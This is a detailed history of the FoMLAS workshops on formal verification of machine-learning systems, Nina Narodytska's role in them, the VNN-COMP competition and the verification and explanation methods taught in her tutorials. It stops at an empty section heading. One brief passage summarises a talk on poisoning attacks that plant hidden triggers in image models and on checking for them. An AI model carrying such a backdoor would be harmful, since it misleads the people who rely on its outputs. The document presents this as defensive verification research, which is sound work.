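# Nina Narodytska and the FoMLAS workshops on formal methods for machine learning systems

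## What were the FoMLAS workshops for?

FoMLAS, the Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems, was a yearly meeting for computer scientists who wanted to check self-driving cars, drones and similar machines by mathematical proof. ("ML" stands for machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from examples instead of a programmer's instructions.) It ran under that name from 2018 to 2023 and became part of the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) in 2024. SAIV's organisers describe the symposium as a continuation of FoMLAS and another workshop, WOLVERINE. Nina Narodytska chaired the 2019 edition of FoMLAS with Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and remained an organiser afterwards.

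Narodytska's background is in constraint solving, which involves writing programs that search for a solution to a large set of conditions or show that none exists. *Rigorous Verification and Explanation of ML Models* (Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, 2020), the page for a tutorial she co-taught, lists her as a senior researcher at VMware Research, the research arm of a large software company. TU Wien's *Nina Narodytska*, a biography from about 2024, lists her as a staff researcher at what had by then become VMware Research by Broadcom. Before VMware, she took a doctorate at the University of New South Wales, held postdoctoral posts at Toronto and Carnegie Mellon, and worked at Samsung Research America. She still seems to be at Broadcom, since *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, May 2026), on which she is the fourth author, lists it as her affiliation.

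### Why a trained network is hard to check

A programmer writes out line by line what a lift should do, so a colleague can read the code and look for mistakes. A neural network instead consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do with a new input. *When to Trust AI* (2023) contrasts neural networks with the usual object of verification, a program that can be modelled as a set of states and the permitted steps between them.

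So engineers test, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Pictures in the widely used MNIST collection of handwritten digits are greyscale, 28 pixels on a side, with 256 shades. There are $256^{784}$ possible pictures in this format, or about $10^{1888}$. Even if each pixel of a single picture can only stay as it is or move by one shade, a change no human viewer would notice, there are up to $3^{784}$ variants, or about $10^{374}$. Wu and colleagues likewise complain that tests of ordinary programs cover only finitely many cases, however many a developer runs.

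*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field as it stood when FoMLAS began. It credits the revival of interest in verification to work from 2014 and 2015 on adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to a correctly classified input that make even a state-of-the-art network give a wrong answer. It also cites a remark by the machine-learning researcher Percy Liang that networks are usually graded only on accuracy, which rewards behaviour that is good on average. Good average behaviour is not enough for safety-critical systems such as brakes.

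Narodytska (2018) started from the same worry in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, the abstract of a tutorial she gave that year. She asked whether we can trust these networks when we do not understand how they reach their decisions. She suggested writing down properties that we want a network to have, then verifying whether it has them.

### What it means to prove something about a network

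Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property for every allowed input, or finding an input that breaks it. A property here is a precise condition linking inputs to outputs: if the input meets this requirement, the output must meet that one. Given a network $f$, a set $X$ of allowed inputs and a property $P$ of outputs, the verification problem is to

$$\text{prove } P(f(x)) \text{ for every } x \in X, \quad \text{or return an } x \in X \text{ for which } P(f(x)) \text{ is false.}$$

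The $x$ in the second case is a counterexample.

The standard example of a property is robustness, which means that the network's answer does not change when its input changes by no more than a set amount. For a picture $x_0$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, let $X$ be the set of all pictures within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, and let $P$ be "the label is the one $f$ gives to $x_0$". If $\varepsilon$ is one shade per pixel, a single proof covers all $10^{374}$ variants, but pictures outside that neighbourhood need separate proofs. Researchers call such a property local, and they call a property global if it ranges over all possible inputs. Leofante and colleagues also describe equivalence, where two networks must agree on every allowed input. An engineer who could prove equivalence might replace a large network with a small one to save memory and energy.

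A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. The field treats unsoundness as worse than incompleteness, as shown by the rules of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which verification tools run on the same networks and properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring: ten points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample, zero for running out of time or returning "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong result, so one wrong result cancels fifteen correct ones. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must supply its counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input. This check is quick, and there is no equally quick way to check a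 claimed proof.

Even sound verification methods have limits. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while a computer running the network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may pass or fail depending on the details of the machine used.

Two kinds of program do much of the searching. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. An SMT solver extends this to arithmetic and other theories, so that the formula can contain statements about numbers. Leofante and colleagues work through a small case:

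$$x \ge y \;\wedge\; (y > 0 \vee x > 0) \;\wedge\; y \le 0$$

The solver first replaces each comparison with a letter, which gives $A \wedge (B \vee C) \wedge \neg B$. A SAT solver finds that this formula is true when $A$ and $C$ are true and $B$ is false. A second component then checks whether any real numbers satisfy $x \ge y$, $x > 0$ and $y \le 0$ together. Some do, such as $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. If none had, the solver would have added a condition to the formula ruling out that combination and searched again.

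To verify a network this way, one writes the network and the set $X$ as conditions and adds the opposite of the desired property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds throughout $X$. Ignatiev and colleagues summarize this for their tutorial audience as the question "is there an input that violates a given property?"

By 2018, then, researchers already knew in principle how to verify neural networks, but the networks' size was an obstacle. The first algorithmic attempt that Leofante and colleagues record, from 2010, handled networks with tens of units. By 2017 a specialised SMT solver could handle 1,800 ReLUs, but well-known image classifiers had millions of parameters. The gap has not closed, and Ladner and colleagues still called neural network verification an open problem in November 2026.

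### What the organisers asked for

In their survey, Leofante and colleagues also described a more social problem. They called machine learning and automated reasoning two AI communities "separated at birth", and said the first challenge was to get them to coordinate. They wanted shared file formats and a common library of test problems, since nearly every group was then reporting results on its own case studies. A workshop is an obvious place to start such work, and Luca Pulina, who co-wrote the survey, joined the FoMLAS programme committee in 2019.

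The stated goal of the FoMLAS workshops was to encourage discussion of how formal methods could increase the predictability, explainability and accountability of autonomous systems that use machine learning. It barely changed in six years, and Amir, Isac and colleagues (2023) repeated it in almost the same words in *Editor's Preface*, for the last edition under the old name. The three terms are clearest in the 2018 FoMLAS call for papers, by the founding chairs Chih-Hong Cheng and Indranil Saha, who had in mind self-driving cars and the shift towards deep learning in building them. Explainability meant being able to explain what goes on inside the algorithm. Predictability, which they paired with correctness, meant knowing what the algorithm will do next and how well it copes with situations outside its training. Accountability concerned whether anyone could find the root cause of an accident,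 and who was to blame.

A year later, Katz (2019) made the questions more concrete in *2nd Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS 2019)*, the call for the edition he chaired with Narodytska. He asked whether someone can explain why their drone turned at a certain angle and predict what it will do next, and whether they can be certain that their car will never accelerate towards a pedestrian.

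Of these questions, the one about the pedestrian is closest to the verification problem stated above. "Never" is a claim about every $x$ in $X$, and "does not accelerate" can serve as $P$. $X$ should be the set of all camera images with a pedestrian ahead, but nobody knows how to write that set as a formula over pixels. Robustness avoids this problem because it is defined around one image that a human has already labelled. That is part of its appeal, but it also means that robustness is not the guarantee the car's owner wants. The question about the drone's turn is of a different kind, because it is about the reasons for one decision. A proof might help locate a fault, but a solver can't determine who is to blame for it.

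The topics that Katz and Narodytska invited reflect this spread. The first on their list was formal specification for systems with learned components, which is the difficulty with $X$. Next came methods based on SAT and SMT solvers, and methods based on mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises under linear conditions when some of the variables must be whole numbers. They also asked for work on explainability and on hybrid systems, in which digital decisions interact with continuous physical motion (a drone's controller and its flight path, for example). More surprisingly for a workshop on formal methods, they welcomed testing and statistical approaches, which need not yield a proof about every input. A statistical method might instead estimate how likely a random input is to violate the property. This breadth seems sensible, given how small the networks whose properties could be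 proved were.

The call had three categories of submission. Original papers had to contain new research, with enough detail for reviewers to judge it. Presentation-only papers covered work that had recently appeared or was under review elsewhere. Katz said these were admitted because people at the workshop might not have heard of the work. This was useful in a field split between two communities with different conferences. Extended abstracts described work in progress and could be as short as a couple of pages. Reviewers were to judge them by how much they would interest the community. All submissions went through peer review and had a ten-page limit, and the organisers planned to post the accepted papers online on the day of the workshop as informal proceedings.

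The 2018 rules had been stricter. Cheng and Saha accepted only unpublished work that was not under consideration elsewhere, promised each submission at least three referees, and judged papers on novelty, relevance and technical merit.

### The first edition and where it met

Narodytska does not appear to have been a founder of the series. Cheng, of the German research institute fortiss, and Saha, of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, chaired the first edition. Their FoMLAS call lists nine programme committee members as of 11 September 2017. She is not among them, though others may have been added later. She and Cheng did share an interest in verifying binarized networks, whose weights and activations are almost all +1 or -1. The 2018 survey credits each of them with a 2017 paper on the subject.

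Accounts differ on where that first meeting took place. Amir, Katz, Narodytska and colleagues write that FoMLAS began in 2018 and met every year alongside CAV, the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification. But Cheng and Saha had announced the first meeting for 21 April 2018 in Thessaloniki, as a satellite of ETAPS, the European Joint Conferences on Theory and Practice of Software.

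ETAPS's own pages match the announcement, except for the date. Its published schedule lists FoMLAS on Friday 20 April, from 8:00 to 17:30, in the room Amfitrion I. The organisers of MARS, another workshop scheduled that day, noted that ETAPS had moved their date forward by one day, and FoMLAS presumably moved with it. Better evidence that the workshop took place comes from ETAPS's later record of the 2018 proceedings, which includes FoMLAS among thirteen satellite workshops and omits HotSpot, a security workshop that ETAPS had marked as cancelled. This entry in a table is weaker evidence than a programme or a set of slides would be, but it comes from the host.

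The workshops' numbering rules out a second meeting in 2018, at CAV. Katz and Narodytska called the 2019 workshop the second, and the 2023 workshop was the sixth according to its preface, so 2018 had only one edition, which ETAPS has a record of. Most likely, the arrangement described in the preface began in 2019 and was dated a year too early. None of the preface's four signatories had chaired the Thessaloniki meeting.

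Cheng and Saha had also planned to publish a volume of proceedings on 1 May 2018, with final papers due on 24 March. The ETAPS record lists only "no proceedings" for FoMLAS. This may have contributed to the more relaxed format the following year, though Katz did not give it as a reason.

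## What did Narodytska organise, and what became of the workshops?

Narodytska chaired five FoMLAS workshops in a row, from the second in 2019 to the sixth in 2023, and was then one of seven chairs of the first symposium under the SAIV name. Katz chaired all six meetings with her, but the other chairs changed. The last column of the table leaves out tutorials, invited talks and papers from the VNN-COMP competition.

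| Year | Meeting | Place | Chairs | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FoMLAS | New York | Katz, Narodytska | unknown |
| 2020 | FoMLAS | online | Albarghouthi, Katz, Narodytska | unknown |
| 2021 | FoMLAS | online | Albarghouthi, Katz, Narodytska | unknown |
| 2022 | FoMLAS | Haifa | Isac, Katz, Narodytska | 17 presented, 8 printed |
| 2023 | FoMLAS | Paris | Amir, Isac, Katz, Narodytska | 14 presented, 6 printed |
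| 2024 | SAIV | Montreal | Avni, Giacobbe, Johnson, Katz, Lukina, Narodytska, Schilling | 9 printed |
| 2025 | SAIV | Zagreb | Giacobbe, Lukina | 13 printed |
| 2026 | SAIV | Lisbon | Avni, Schilling | 17 printed |

### Five editions of FoMLAS

For the third edition, Katz (2020), in *CFP*, announced a meeting in Los Angeles and a third chair, Aws Albarghouthi of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. CAV (2020) then moved all its workshops online because of the pandemic. Katz's call included one topic new since 2019, the verification of quantized and low-precision networks, which store each weight in only a few bits. The binarized networks that interested both Narodytska and Cheng are the extreme case, with one bit per weight. Cheng was on the programme committee, so either could have suggested the topic, but the call does not credit anyone.

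The same three people organised the 2021 edition, according to Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska's page *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS)*, which offered recordings of the event.

In 2022 FoMLAS met in person again and grew to two days. It was in Haifa, where CAV was part of FLoC, a large gathering of logic conferences. Omri Isac, from Katz's university, took Albarghouthi's place. Springer printed eight of the 17 papers in a volume shared with a workshop on numerical software. In its preface, Isac, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *Software Verification and Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, report that at least two committee members reviewed each submission and that the committee accepted them all. (The preface still has the placeholder "XX blind" where it should specify whether reviewers knew the authors' names.)

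FLoC's programmes *FoMLAS on Sunday, July 31st* (2022) and *FoMLAS on Monday, August 1st* (2022) give abstracts of the talks. Isac's talk was about how hard it is to check a claimed proof, which matters because researchers had already found errors in verification tools. He described a way for one family of tools to produce a certificate that a simpler program can check. The method worked in almost all cases on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and it added little running time.

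Youcheng Sun talked about poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training data so that a hidden trigger in a picture later makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. He showed how to write the absence of such a trigger as a property that existing tools can check, so that any counterexample is a candidate trigger. Natan Levy used a statistical approach, which the organisers had invited since 2019, to estimate how likely a small random change to an input is to cause a mistake.

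Marco Casadio reported that a verifier could not confirm that a sentence classifier was robust over the larger regions he cared about, even though a straight boundary could almost separate the classes.

The 2023 workshop in Paris included a tutorial on Vehicle, a language that Luca Arnaboldi had presented in Haifa the year before. A user writes a property once, in readable form, and Vehicle translates it for the software that trains the network, the verifier, and proof assistants used to reason about the larger system containing the network. Amir and colleagues also list two invited talks, one by Corina Păsăreanu on verifying autonomous systems component by component and one by the VNN-COMP organisers on that year's competition.

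None of these talks was by Narodytska. FoMLAS did not list her as a speaker in 2022, and she wrote none of the papers printed in 2022 or 2023. The 2019 and 2020 calls and the 2021 page name no speakers, so it is unclear whether she spoke at those editions. Her TU Wien biography lists eight conferences and schools where she gave invited talks or tutorials between 2018 and 2024. FoMLAS is not among them, though a short contributed talk would not appear in such a list. There is no documented talk by her at FoMLAS, and she contributed as an organiser.

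### What a chair does

The chairs of a workshop like this write the call for papers, recruit the programme committee, assign submissions to reviewers, invite speakers and arrange the timetable. Proceedings editors collect the final versions, write a preface and deal with the publisher. The same people often do both jobs, as they did here.

Neither title implies that Narodytska agreed with the papers, especially in 2022, when the committee accepted every submission. The titles also don't show how the organisers divided the work. Katz seems to have handled much of the publicity, since he sent out the calls for 2019, 2020 and 2024. Two details suggest, but don't prove, that Narodytska saw the 2023 proceedings through to publication. In dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, the entry *FoMLAS@CAV 2023* lists her first among the four editors, out of alphabetical order. The preface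 also has a Palo Alto dateline, which matches VMware Research's address, while the other three editors worked in Jerusalem.

### The community around the workshops

Many of the same researchers also met elsewhere. In March 2019, four months before the New York workshop, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a three-day symposium on verifying neural networks. The programme, AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* (2019), lists Narodytska on a five-person panel on the first afternoon. A talk the next morning covered a taxonomy of ways to reason about neural networks, which she had written with Leofante, Pulina and Armando Tacchella, her co-authors on the 2018 survey. Katz was there too, with a verification tool called Marabou. The following month, Katz (2019), in *CFP*, named twelve programme committee members for FoMLAS. Seven of them had opened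 the symposium, spoken at it or co-written one of its papers.

Clark Barrett of Stanford and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London opened the symposium, which ended with a discussion of benchmark formats, meaning shared ways to write down test problems. Less than three weeks later, Barrett welcomed members to a new mailing list, vnn-list. Katz posted the FoMLAS call there the next day, and the list has since carried announcements for VNN-COMP and SAIV too.

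By 2020 the community had two workshops at the same conference. FoMLAS met online on 19 July, and a separate Workshop on Verification of Neural Networks (VNN), led by Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson, met on 21 July. The VNN talks were recorded for participants to watch in advance, leaving two hours for live questions. The last half hour was mostly about a new competition, VNN-COMP.

### How the competition works

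The organisers of the first competition did not rank the tools. SAIL (2020), an Imperial College group that entered two tools, called the competition friendly for that reason. The competition's main aim was to standardise and share test problems. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) records that ranking began in 2021, and that by 2022 more teams were taking part and some of the problems came from industry.

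Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the current procedure in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one digit classifier with a hundred pictures to check for robustness. The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours.

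The networks come in a common file format called ONNX and the properties in another called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like.

Teams must fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final instances, so that no team can tune its tool to the answers. Each team also chooses one of three types of rented Amazon computer, which cost about the same but have different mixes of ordinary processors and graphics chips. The organisers then install and run every tool automatically.

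The organisers score each instance by the rules described earlier, then rescale the points on each benchmark. If tool $t$ earns $p_{t,b}$ points on benchmark $b$, its final score is

$$S_t = \sum_b 100 \cdot \frac{p_{t,b}}{\max_u p_{u,b}},$$

where the maximum is over all the tools $u$ in the competition. If the best tool on a benchmark earns 800 points and another earns 600, they receive 100 and 75. A benchmark with six hard instances therefore counts as much as one with a hundred. Earlier competitions also gave a bonus for speed, but in 2025 any correct answer within the time limit was worth the same.

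The competing teams vote on the benchmarks. Those supported by at least half the teams go into the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track if they get at least one vote. In 2025 there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Voting gives teams an incentive to choose problems their own tools handle well, so the main ranking could make the field look more capable than it is. The extended track partly remedies this, because the organisers score the less popular problems there.

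The competition had several hosts before settling at SAIV. According to VNN-COMP, it was part of the separate VNN workshop in 2020, of CAV in 2021, and of FoMLAS in 2022 and 2023. In Haifa it had a ninety-minute slot in which Mark Müller and Christopher Brix analysed the results, some successful teams explained their methods, and the audience could suggest changes for the next year.

Narodytska helped to run the workshop that hosted these sessions, but there is no sign that she ran the competition. VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* does not list her on the organising committee or as an author of the annual reports for 2021 to 2025. Her colleague Haoze Wu, who spoke at FoMLAS 2022 about verifying systems that schedule jobs on computer clusters, became a report chair of the competition. The 2025 report gives VMware Research by Broadcom as one of his two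 affiliations.

The common format has lasted as well. Katz planned a special session on it for FoMLAS 2020, and Pulina, Tacchella and two colleagues contributed a paper on supporting it to the 2023 workshop. Matthew Daggitt, one of the Vehicle tutorial's presenters, announced version 2.0 of the format in December 2025. The shared formats and test problems requested in the 2018 survey now largely exist, through the work of many people besides those who wrote it.

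### The merger with WOLVERINE

WOLVERINE, the Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks, was a younger meeting, held from 2021 to 2023. Its subject overlapped heavily with FoMLAS's, but it was built around invited speakers and discussion tables. Its organisers wrote in *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* (2022) that they wanted machine learning and formal methods to "speak a common language", much as Leofante and colleagues had wanted the two communities to coordinate.

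In 2023 WOLVERINE and FoMLAS clashed. *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes WOLVERINE's meeting at CAV in Paris on 17 July, which was also the first day of FoMLAS. About 30 people came to each session. Lomuscio, who had served on FoMLAS programme committees, gave the keynote, and the speakers then led discussions on subjects such as safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error without being allowed to do anything dangerous. The organisers promised to bring WOLVERINE back the next year, but it merged with FoMLAS instead to form a new symposium. The calls for the symposium do not give a reason for the merger, though the clash would have been a good one.

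Katz (2024), in *Call for Papers*, named seven programme chairs for the joint meeting in Montreal, including himself, Narodytska and Johnson, a founder of VNN-COMP. The committee included 13 of the 15 members of the 2022 FoMLAS committee and all three of that year's chairs.

Katz promised only informal proceedings, with a formal volume if enough people were interested. Another version of the call, SAIV's *7th Symposium on AI Verification* (2024), promised publication by Springer, which later published a volume. The dblp record, *1st International Symposium on AI Verification 2024*, lists all seven chairs, including Narodytska, alphabetically as the volume's editors. She also co-wrote one of the nine papers, on using models trained on both pictures and text to analyse other neural networks. It was her first paper in any of the series' printed volumes.

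The call lists the meeting as the seventh because the organisers counted the six editions of FoMLAS from 2018 to 2023. The Springer volume has "First International Symposium" in its title because its numbering includes only meetings under the new name. Both counts have continued. Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) call the 2025 symposium the eighth in *Preface*, which is in a volume titled "Second". Neither count includes WOLVERINE's editions.

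### SAIV since 2024

SAIV has become more selective than FoMLAS was. For the 2025 meeting in Zagreb, three committee members reviewed each of 28 submissions, and the chairs published 13 papers, including four extended abstracts, along with four short papers by VNN-COMP participants. Round-table discussions followed the invited talks, preserving something of WOLVERINE. *AI Verification* (2026), the proceedings of the Lisbon meeting, contains 17 full papers and four competition papers, chosen from 34 submissions.

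By then the organisers had dropped extended abstracts, which had let FoMLAS authors present unfinished work. Authors could still present a paper without having it printed, and SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026) also invited test problems and case studies. The subject had also widened beyond autonomous machines. SAIV covers both formal methods for checking AI and AI as a tool for formal methods, for example in writing programs or proving theorems. That suits Narodytska's more recent interests, since TU Wien's biography mentions her work using large language models to help verify programs.

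Narodytska has not chaired the symposium since the 2024 edition in Montreal. SAIV's *CfP—The 8th International Symposium on AI Verification* (2025) lists Mirco Giacobbe and Anna Lukina as programme chairs, and they alone edited that year's volume. Guy Avni and Christian Schilling chaired the 2026 edition. All four were among the seven chairs in 2024, so the symposium seems to have switched to choosing two chairs from that group. Katz has not returned as a programme chair either, and Johnson has stayed on as a general chair of VNN-COMP. Narodytska may still review papers for SAIV, but the 2025 and 2026 calls do not list the programme committee. Her last documented role as an organiser was in 2024.

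## What did her tutorials teach about checking neural networks?

Narodytska's documented teaching took place at other conferences. She gave a tutorial on verification at FMCAD in 2018, co-presented two more at AAAI and IJCAI, and in 2021 helped organise a day of lectures at CPAIOR, a conference on constraint programming, AI and operations research.

Narodytska gave the FMCAD tutorial alone. It was scheduled for two hours on the morning of 30 October (FMCAD, 2018), five months after her survey with Leofante, Pulina and Tacchella came out. The conference is about formal methods for designing hardware and other computer systems, so much of her audience probably knew solvers better than neural networks.

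She taught the other two with Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and Kuldeep Meel. They presented one at AAAI on 8 February 2020 and the other on 8 January 2021, as part of the delayed IJCAI 2020. *Logic-Enabled Learning, Verification & Explanation of ML Models* (Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, 2021) divided the IJCAI tutorial into five parts. Marques-Silva introduced the solvers, Meel covered learning models simple enough to read, Narodytska covered robustness in Part 3, Ignatiev covered explanations, and Marques-Silva closed. Narodytska probably taught verification at AAAI too, but that is a guess based on her part in the IJCAI tutorial eleven months later.

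CPAIOR's page for the 2021 master class, *Explanation and Verification of Machine Learning Models*, lists her and Ignatiev as organisers and six other people as speakers, including Katz and Lomuscio.

### The methods in the FMCAD tutorial

Narodytska sorted the methods for ordinary networks into three families. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how they differ:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

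Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5. A person can see that $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and so never exceeds 1, but a verification program has only the weights and units to work with.

One family encodes the network as conditions for an integer programming or SMT solver. Marques-Silva showed a common encoding at IJCAI. If $t$ is the sum arriving at a ReLU and $y$ is its output, the conditions are

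$$t = y - s, \quad y \ge 0, \quad s \ge 0, \quad z = 1 \Rightarrow y \le 0, \quad z = 0 \Rightarrow s \le 0,$$

where $z$ is 0 or 1. The variable $s$ holds the negative part that the ReLU throws away, and $z$ acts as a switch. If $t = -3$, then $z = 1$, $y = 0$ and $s = 3$. Our example has two switches and therefore four settings. Two of them allow only $x = 0$, where the output is 0. The other two cover positive and negative $x$, and the output reaches at most 1 in each. No setting allows an output above 1.5, so the property holds.

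Another family of methods uses global optimisation, treating the network as a non-linear function and looking for its largest value over the allowed inputs. Trying inputs can't establish a maximum by itself, so some of these methods also use a limit on how fast the output can change. Each ReLU in the example changes by at most one unit per unit of $x$, so their sum changes by at most two. The output is 0.5 at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$, and every allowed input lies within 0.5 of one of those points. The output therefore cannot exceed $0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, which is just low enough. Two points suffice here because there is only one input, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a picture can have hundreds of pixels.

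The remaining family, abstract interpretation, replaces the inputs with a shape that contains them all. It pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that no possible output falls outside. The simplest shape is an interval. Since $x$ and $-x$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, each ReLU returns a value in $[0, 1]$, and the sum lies in $[0, 2]$. That bound is correct but too loose to show whether $y$ can exceed 1.5, because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they can't both return 1 for the same $x$.

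Splitting the interval at zero fixes this. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the second ReLU returns 0, so $y$ is at most 1. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, the first ReLU returns 0, and $y$ is again at most 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, which completes the proof.

Narodytska finished with binarized networks, which a SAT solver can handle without arithmetic on real numbers. Another FMCAD tutorial that afternoon covered one attraction of SAT solvers, proofs that let an independent program check a solver's claim that no solution exists. One such proof, for a problem in pure mathematics, took up about two petabytes.

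### Why the number of cases explodes

Once we know whether each ReLU passes its input on or returns zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and all of them occur if each ReLU has its own input that can be positive or negative. For 2,000 ReLUs, that is about $10^{602}$ patterns.

Splitting can run into this. Take $m$ copies of the example, each with its own input, add up their outputs, and try to prove that the total is at most $m$. This is true, but any box that contains two different corners of the input space must include all of $[-1, 1]$ for at least one input, which contributes 2 to the interval bound. Every other input contributes at least 1, so the bound is at least $m + 1$, which is too high. The proof therefore needs a separate box for each of the $2^m$ corners, which is over a billion boxes for 30 inputs.

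A person would solve the copies one at a time. Good solvers also find shortcuts, and the tutorial's case for formal methods depended on this. Marques-Silva's example was a puzzle in which 100 agents had to cross a grid without colliding. The final formula had 2,946,190 variables, and the whole search took about 17 seconds. In the early 1990s, solvers could handle a few hundred variables. An exponential worst case is therefore a weak reason to give up, though a solver's success with one kind of formula doesn't guarantee success with another.

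### The five groups in the IJCAI tutorial

By January 2021 Narodytska was classifying methods differently, by whether they change how the network is trained and by what the user can be sure of afterwards.

| Group | Changes training? | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | no | settles whether the property holds | about 2,000 neurons |
| Sound but incomplete | no | can prove the property, or may return "do not know" | about 10,000 neurons |
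| Adversarial training | yes | makes networks more robust in practice | no guarantee |
| Certified training | yes | can prove the property | misses some true cases, lowers accuracy, scales poorly |
| Easier-to-verify networks | yes | helps existing solvers | no guarantee of robustness |

The solver encodings belong in the top row. The row below includes interval bounds without splitting and tighter shapes that preserve some of the connections between units.

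The three groups that change training are meant to counter attacks like one on Narodytska's slides. A network labelled a picture "tabby cat" with 88% confidence, but after a small perturbation it labelled the picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Researchers had proposed many defences, and she cited a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner on how to get around them.

Adversarial training uses such attacks as training material. For each picture $I$ with label $L$ in a small batch, the program searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the perturbed picture:

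$$\min_\theta \sum_{(I, L)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(I + \delta), L\big).$$

The inner search usually takes repeated small steps in whichever direction increases the error. It can miss the worst perturbation, so the result carries no guarantee.

Certified training replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound that a program can calculate reliably. If training lowers this bound enough, the network is provably robust on that picture. But the bound may be far above the true maximum, as 2 was above 1 in the example. The network then loses accuracy because it is trained to meet a stricter requirement than robustness, and the method still fails to certify some pictures on which the network is robust.

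The last group leaves the proof to a solver but trains the network to be easier for the solver to check. One technique, by Xiao and colleagues, encourages the lower and upper bounds on a unit's incoming sum to have the same sign. If $x$ in the example ranged only from 0.2 to 1, it would be clear in advance whether each ReLU was active, and the solver wouldn't need to split the problem into cases. The solver may then quickly find that the network isn't robust. Narodytska's research on binarized networks falls in this group, and she spent much of the session on it.

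### How large a network?

The limits of 2,000 and 10,000 neurons are now out of date, and they may have been too low even at the time. The four papers Narodytska listed for complete methods all dated from 2017. In his abstract for her master class later in 2021, Lomuscio wrote that verifying networks with "hundreds of thousands of nodes" had become feasible. His talk covered both exact and approximate methods, so his figure isn't directly comparable with either of hers.

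The number of neurons is also a rather poor measure of difficulty. If the allowed inputs differ very little, most ReLUs in a large network may never switch between active and inactive, so the solver has few cases to check. A much smaller network can be harder if the allowed inputs vary widely. VNN-COMP scores tools on many different benchmarks, which is more informative than a single size limit.

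One objection is that these methods don't help with large language models, which now attract most of the worry about AI. Size is one obstacle. Another is that these models multiply computed quantities by one another, so the formula would not be linear even after fixing every on-off switch. It's also unclear what to prove. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas changing a pixel by one shade doesn't change what a picture shows, and nobody has a formula for "gives no dangerous advice".

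I think the objection succeeds against any hope of using the tutorials' methods to certify a whole chatbot.

 

Narodytska's closing slide gives the better reply, that smaller networks are useful in many practical applications. Katz's talk at the master class covered one, a prototype system for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding. Its networks have few inputs, and engineers can write down what the system must never do. Another reply is that one can check a language model's output instead of the model itself. Ordinary verification tools can examine the output if it is a program, but not if it is an answer in plain English. Narodytska has since worked on this approach.

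### Explaining one prediction

The tutorials' other half used the same solvers to explain predictions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that by itself guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. If the model $f$ predicts $c$ for an input $v$, the explanation is a set $E$ of features such that

$$\text{for every } x: \quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in E, \text{ then } f(x) = c,$$

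and no smaller set contained in $E$ will do. This is a verification problem in which the allowed inputs are those that agree with $v$ on $E$.

Ignatiev's procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one. Each time, a solver searches for an input that has the same values for the remaining features but gets a different prediction. If none exists, the procedure drops the feature permanently. Suppose a model predicts yes when $x_1$ is true and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is true, and all three are true in the case at hand. The procedure keeps $x_1$ because dropping it could change the prediction. It then drops $x_2$, since $x_1$ and $x_3$ are enough to guarantee a yes. It now has to keep $x_3$, so the explanation is $\{x_1, x_3\}$. If the procedure had tried $x_3$ before $x_2$, it would have returned $\{x_1, x_2\}$, which is equally valid.

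Finding a minimal explanation takes one solver call per feature. Finding the smallest explanation is much harder and often brings little benefit. On a heart-disease data set with 13 features, the integer programming solver took an average of 0.32 seconds to find a minimal explanation, and these explanations averaged 8.62 features. Finding the smallest took 5.14 seconds and reduced the average to 7.89 features. The networks in these experiments had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, far below even the old size limits for verification.

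### The table of incorrect explanations

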